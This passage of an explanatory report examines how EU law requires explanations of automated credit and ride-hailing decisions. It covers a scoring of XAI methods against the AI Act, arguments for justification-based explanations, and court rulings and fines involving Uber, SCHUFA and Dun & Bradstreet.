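None of these laws names a method such as LIME or SHAP, so companies have to work out what would satisfy them. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They also judged which properties each part of the Act requires, and for Article 86 they judged that explanations should be faithful, robust and short.

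In their formula, a mandatory property counts fully, a preferable one counts 0.75 and a partial requirement 0.5. Each method gets a weighted average for faithfulness, for robustness and for simplicity, and its overall score is the mean of the three. Anchors, for example, has marks of 1 for stability, which is mandatory, and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which is a partial requirement. Dividing the marks by 5 gives a robustness score of

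(1 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33

Applying the formula to LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE, a method that searches for several different counterfactuals, gives these results:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

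SHAP also ranked first for the provider's duties under Articles 11, 13 and 14. Methods that explain only single outputs, such as Anchors, are unsuitable for Article 11 because it requires documentation of the whole system before anyone uses it.

The ranking is less reliable than its decimal scores make it seem. ChatGPT proposed the first set of marks, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reading the literature. The order stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the marks. If SHAP's two perfect marks for faithfulness fell to 3, its score for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can do no better than guessing about the effect of some changes, which is a good reason to doubt those perfect marks.

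More seriously, none of the ten methods can supply everything Article 86 requires. They all describe how inputs relate to a model's output, but a rejected job candidate is also entitled to know what role the system played, such as whether a recruiter read the application or simply accepted the ranking. That information comes from the employer's procedures and records. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

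*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each computed explanation to describe its meaning and limits. The paper suggests that such cards could help with both Article 13 and Article 86. For example, a loan applicant's card could state that a SHAP value of −100 for income doesn't show what a raise would do. This would prevent some misunderstandings, but the applicant might reasonably ask why the lender didn't explain the effect of a raise instead.

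### Justification instead of technical explanation

Górski thinks the search for the right explanation method is mostly a mistake. These methods grew out of developers' need to find faults in their models, whereas a borrower needs an explanation they can act on or dispute. A lender that hands over feature weights may formally comply with the law while telling the borrower nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

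The alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report that the expert decided the case. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

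European guidelines on the GDPR already point in this direction by asking companies to say which kinds of data they used, why those data are relevant, how they built the person's profile and how they used it in the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive also supports Górski's reading, because it refers to the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. This doesn't settle the matter, since a legislator who wanted a full legal justification could have asked for one.

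The applicant who scored 400 might receive this justification: "We don't lend to people who have both a missed payment and no stable address. Your file shows a missed payment in March, and you have had three addresses this year." She can check each fact, ask whether the policy is lawful and see that correcting the payment should change the result. The Shapley values identify the same two features but don't include a policy she could challenge or a date she could look up.

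A justification doesn't have to reflect how the decision was made. A judge can write sound reasons for a ruling that came from prejudice. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules could catch a wrong date or a policy that doesn't exist, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal that the score had relied on something the justification left out, such as the applicant's nationality.

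This is an argument for keeping technical explanation, but mainly for auditors and regulators, who should test whether the reasons given to borrowers match what the model does across thousands of cases. The borrower should get reasons she can check against her own records. The lender should also be held to the reasons it gives. If it tells one applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment and an unstable address, but approves others with the same problems, it should have to explain the difference.

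## Court cases and fines over missing explanations

Several people in Europe have sued for explanations of automated decisions and won, but in two of the best-known cases the company still hadn't given a proper explanation after losing. Most of the rulings concern drivers whose accounts a ride-hailing company had closed, or people a credit agency had rated a poor risk. They are based on the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of fully automated decisions.

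### Uber and Ola drivers

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on the drivers' claims against Uber and its competitor Ola. The court classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*). The court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out that this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

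Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud at first lost in court. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that two employees on a specialist team had to agree before it closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court accepted this explanation.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the same procedure and ruled for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that Uber couldn't explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber hadn't shown that its Kraków team's review was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing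 the account, which made real human involvement plausible. Uber had also told this driver what the alleged fraud was, while its messages to the others gave no details.

The outcome gives companies a good reason to talk to people before cutting off their income. It also means that one conversation can exempt a mostly automated decision from the right to an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting the right to fully automated decisions. The wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading, which Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020.

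Drivers in the linked appeals had also asked how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. The court largely granted their requests. As Metikoš explains, Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors in their decisions and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. For a fraud score, this might mean saying that unexplained detours counted for more than cancelled trips, without revealing how many detours trigger an alert.

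Six months later, in October 2023, the District Court found that Uber still hadn't complied in the case of two drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had only added details about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, and had given no information about the automated part. The two drivers could claim penalties of €4,000 a day, which came to €584,000 for 146 days of delay. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. The court considered Uber's explanation to the third driver who had won the appeal sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

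### When one company scores and another refuses

Credit decisions often involve two companies, and each can refer the applicant to the other. The bank doesn't know how the credit agency calculated the score, and the agency can say that it didn't refuse the loan.

After a bank refused a German customer a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a large credit agency, about her data. She received her score and some general information about how it was calculated, according to Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers?*. The case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it.

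This closes the gap between the two companies, but Hoffmann (2023) notes in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring* that the judgment doesn't settle when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove it. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the score looks decisive. If it refuses 60, a court would need to know why it accepted the other 40, and the applicant doesn't have that information.

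IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, describes what appears to be the same customer's case. SCHUFA had sent the bank a score of about 86% and classed her as a "clearly elevated to high" risk. Someone who saw only the 86% could easily take it for a good mark. SCHUFA answered her several times, and the regional data protection authority found its answers sufficient.

According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled on 19 November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind a customer's score of 85.96%, and that the regulator had to enforce this. If she was the same customer as in the earlier case at the EU Court of Justice, she waited almost two years after that court's judgment for this order. Under US credit law, she would have received a lender's main reasons for refusing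 credit much sooner, but not the weights.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The most important ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case arose after a customer, whom the courts call CK, asked why a mobile phone company in Austria had refused her a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company had refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

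Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from having to tell CK anything more. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The agency lost in October 2019, when the court decided that she couldn't understand from this information how it had arrived at the score.

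That decision was final, but CK still had to get it enforced. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected her application, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since losing. She then sued over the refusal.

More seriously, the Vienna court noticed that the information the agency gave CK showed very good credit standing, while according to the assessment the phone company used, she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The agency's explanation was brief and easy to follow, but it may have described a different calculation from the one that led the company to refuse her the contract.

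The court appointed an expert to work out what CK should receive, then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The table compares the expert's list with the judgment of 27 February 2025.

| Information | The expert's view | The Court of Justice's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CK's own data | Required | Required, under the general right to see one's data |
| The formula | Required | A complex formula alone is not a sufficient explanation |
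| The value given to each factor, and the ranges that receive the same value | Required | No ruling on these items, but she must be able to understand which data the agency used |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Required, so that she could check the explanation | If these contain other people's protected data, a regulator or court decides what she may see |

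The Court held that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a detailed description of every step does not meet the requirement. A company must explain its system even if it is complex.

The Court also called this "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. For fully automated decisions, the ruling largely settles the academic dispute over whether the GDPR contains such a right. The Court reasoned mainly that people need an explanation to exercise their right to contest a decision.

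The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A company that explained a simpler model trained to imitate its real one would risk describing principles it hadn't applied. For the same reason, Dun & Bradstreet couldn't rely on its statement about equal weights. If the real assessment had produced a different result, the agency had to explain how.

The Court suggested that the judges in Vienna could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, which the Court offered as an option but didn't require. It would be short and easy to understand, but it could miss a mistake in her file, as the closest counterfactual did for the applicant who scored 400.

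CK's general right to see her data would help her find a mistake in it, but the judgment doesn't mention a right to have the score recalculated with corrected data.

It also gives her no direct way to check that the explanation is true. With the expert's list of other scores, she could have looked for people with similar data and different results, which might have exposed a false explanation. Under the judgment, a regulator or court may have to make that comparison for her.

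The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the Court doesn't decide the underlying dispute. The Vienna court still had to determine what the agency owed CK, more than five years after she had won a final decision against it.

### Trade secrets as a defence

Companies have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that details of its fraud checks could help drivers evade them and competitors copy them. For example, if a driver knew that the software ignored the first three detours each week, they could take three without being flagged.

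The court accepted that such secrets deserved protection, but not that they justified withholding all information. Metikoš explains that Uber and Ola could give partial information about their systems without exposing those secrets. According to BDK Advokati, the court also noted that the GDPR's exception applies to copies of personal data but not to information about automated decisions.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out blanket exceptions like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret.

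This is a considerable improvement for applicants, because the company can no longer decide alone what it may keep secret. But it works only if the regulator can assess the information it receives. In the Wiesbaden case, the regulator examined SCHUFA's answers and found nothing missing, and a court later reached the opposite conclusion.

In April 2026, the Dutch regulator opened a consultation on 31 pages of draft guidance about the limits of the duty to explain. The draft covers trade secrets and the difference between general and specific explanations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

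### What courts have done since

Two months after the Court of Justice ruled, a regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit agency to give a claimant information about her score. The published headnotes to LG Bayreuth (2025) state that the agency must explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets don't exempt it from doing so. They add that people can claim damages if opaque automated processing leaves them feeling powerless.

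Such damages can be small. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man who had been unable to rent a home or get insurance because of his SCHUFA score. An award of that size is unlikely to change a large agency's behaviour unless many others follow.

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about people's right to information on credit scoring. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the authority ruled some automated credit scoring unlawful. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

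Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take a narrower view. At a hearing on 18 June 2026, its judges signalled that they would probably overturn a Dresden ruling that gave consumers broad rights to information from SCHUFA, according to Ad-hoc News (2026). Their preliminary view was that the full right applies only to automated decisions, and that calculating a score isn't necessarily one. The court scheduled its ruling for 21 October 2026.

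That view is compatible with the 2023 judgment, which treats a score as a decision only when a lender relies on it decisively. But it would make explanations harder to get. Someone who wanted to understand a low score before applying for a mortgage would have no refusal to cite. After a refusal, an applicant might have to find out how the bank had used the score before SCHUFA owed them an explanation.

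SCHUFA is also developing a more transparent scoring model, which will replace the current standard by the end of 2028, according to Ad-hoc News. If the model is simple enough for people to calculate their own scores, it could help far more of them than individual lawsuits do.

### The €824,990,000 fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. France's regulator, CNIL, received the complaint in 2020 and passed it to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

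According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from 2018 to 2022 Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator found that Uber broke the law by making these decisions without human involvement and by not telling drivers enough about them. Uber has since ended both violations.

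Uber disputes much of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had concluded that it did so for three drivers. The parties in that case disagreed partly over whether a review counts as human involvement when the company can't show that the review made any difference.

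Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud and the rest of the five years. The regulator based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. The fine was about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet. The amount could still change, since close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled or is being challenged, according to PPC Land. The rules may also change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 to state that a company may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

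An administrative fine doesn't give the drivers compensation or an explanation of what happened to their accounts. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A Dutch foundation is bringing another collective case over how Uber sets pay and allocates rides. The foundation alleges that these decisions are fully automated and that drivers can't tell how their data affect their income, according to *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, WIE International's summary of the summons.

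The foundation hired economists to estimate the losses from trip records it had obtained through data requests. They concluded that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch records were earning less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these estimates, and drivers who request their data may be those who already suspect that their pay has fallen. Still, the case shows that drivers can also pool raw trip records to measure how their pay changed, even without an explanation of the algorithm.

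### People who never complain

About 120,000 drivers worked for Uber in Europe at the time of the earlier violations, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, and the 171 who complained were about one in 700 of them. They may have had the worst experiences, or may just have known someone at the organisation that took up their case. Their complaint is good evidence of how Uber's system worked, but not of how many drivers it treated unfairly.

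The people in these cases also had unusual persistence or help. A union and a campaign group supported the drivers who sued in Amsterdam. CK pursued a dispute over a €10 phone contract through a regulator, a city authority and three courts.

Many people don't know they could complain. In a survey that the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. Others don't know that a system has made a decision at all. A driver can see that Uber has closed their account, but not that its software offered a better-paid trip to another driver.

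Court records also leave out companies that explain themselves well, because satisfied applicants have no reason to sue. Suppose 10,000 people ask a lender for an explanation, 1,000 get a bad one, and ten of those sue and win. The published rulings would look the same if only 20 people had received a bad explanation. The rulings also leave out anyone who accepted a wrong decision because the explanation was polite and convincing, which the experiment on court rulings suggests could happen.

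Regulators could find out more by choosing cases themselves. They could draw 500 refusals at random from a lender's records, check what explanation, if any, each applicant received, and compare it with how the system reached the decision. The sample would include people who never asked for an explanation, and it would show how often the lender's reasons are true.
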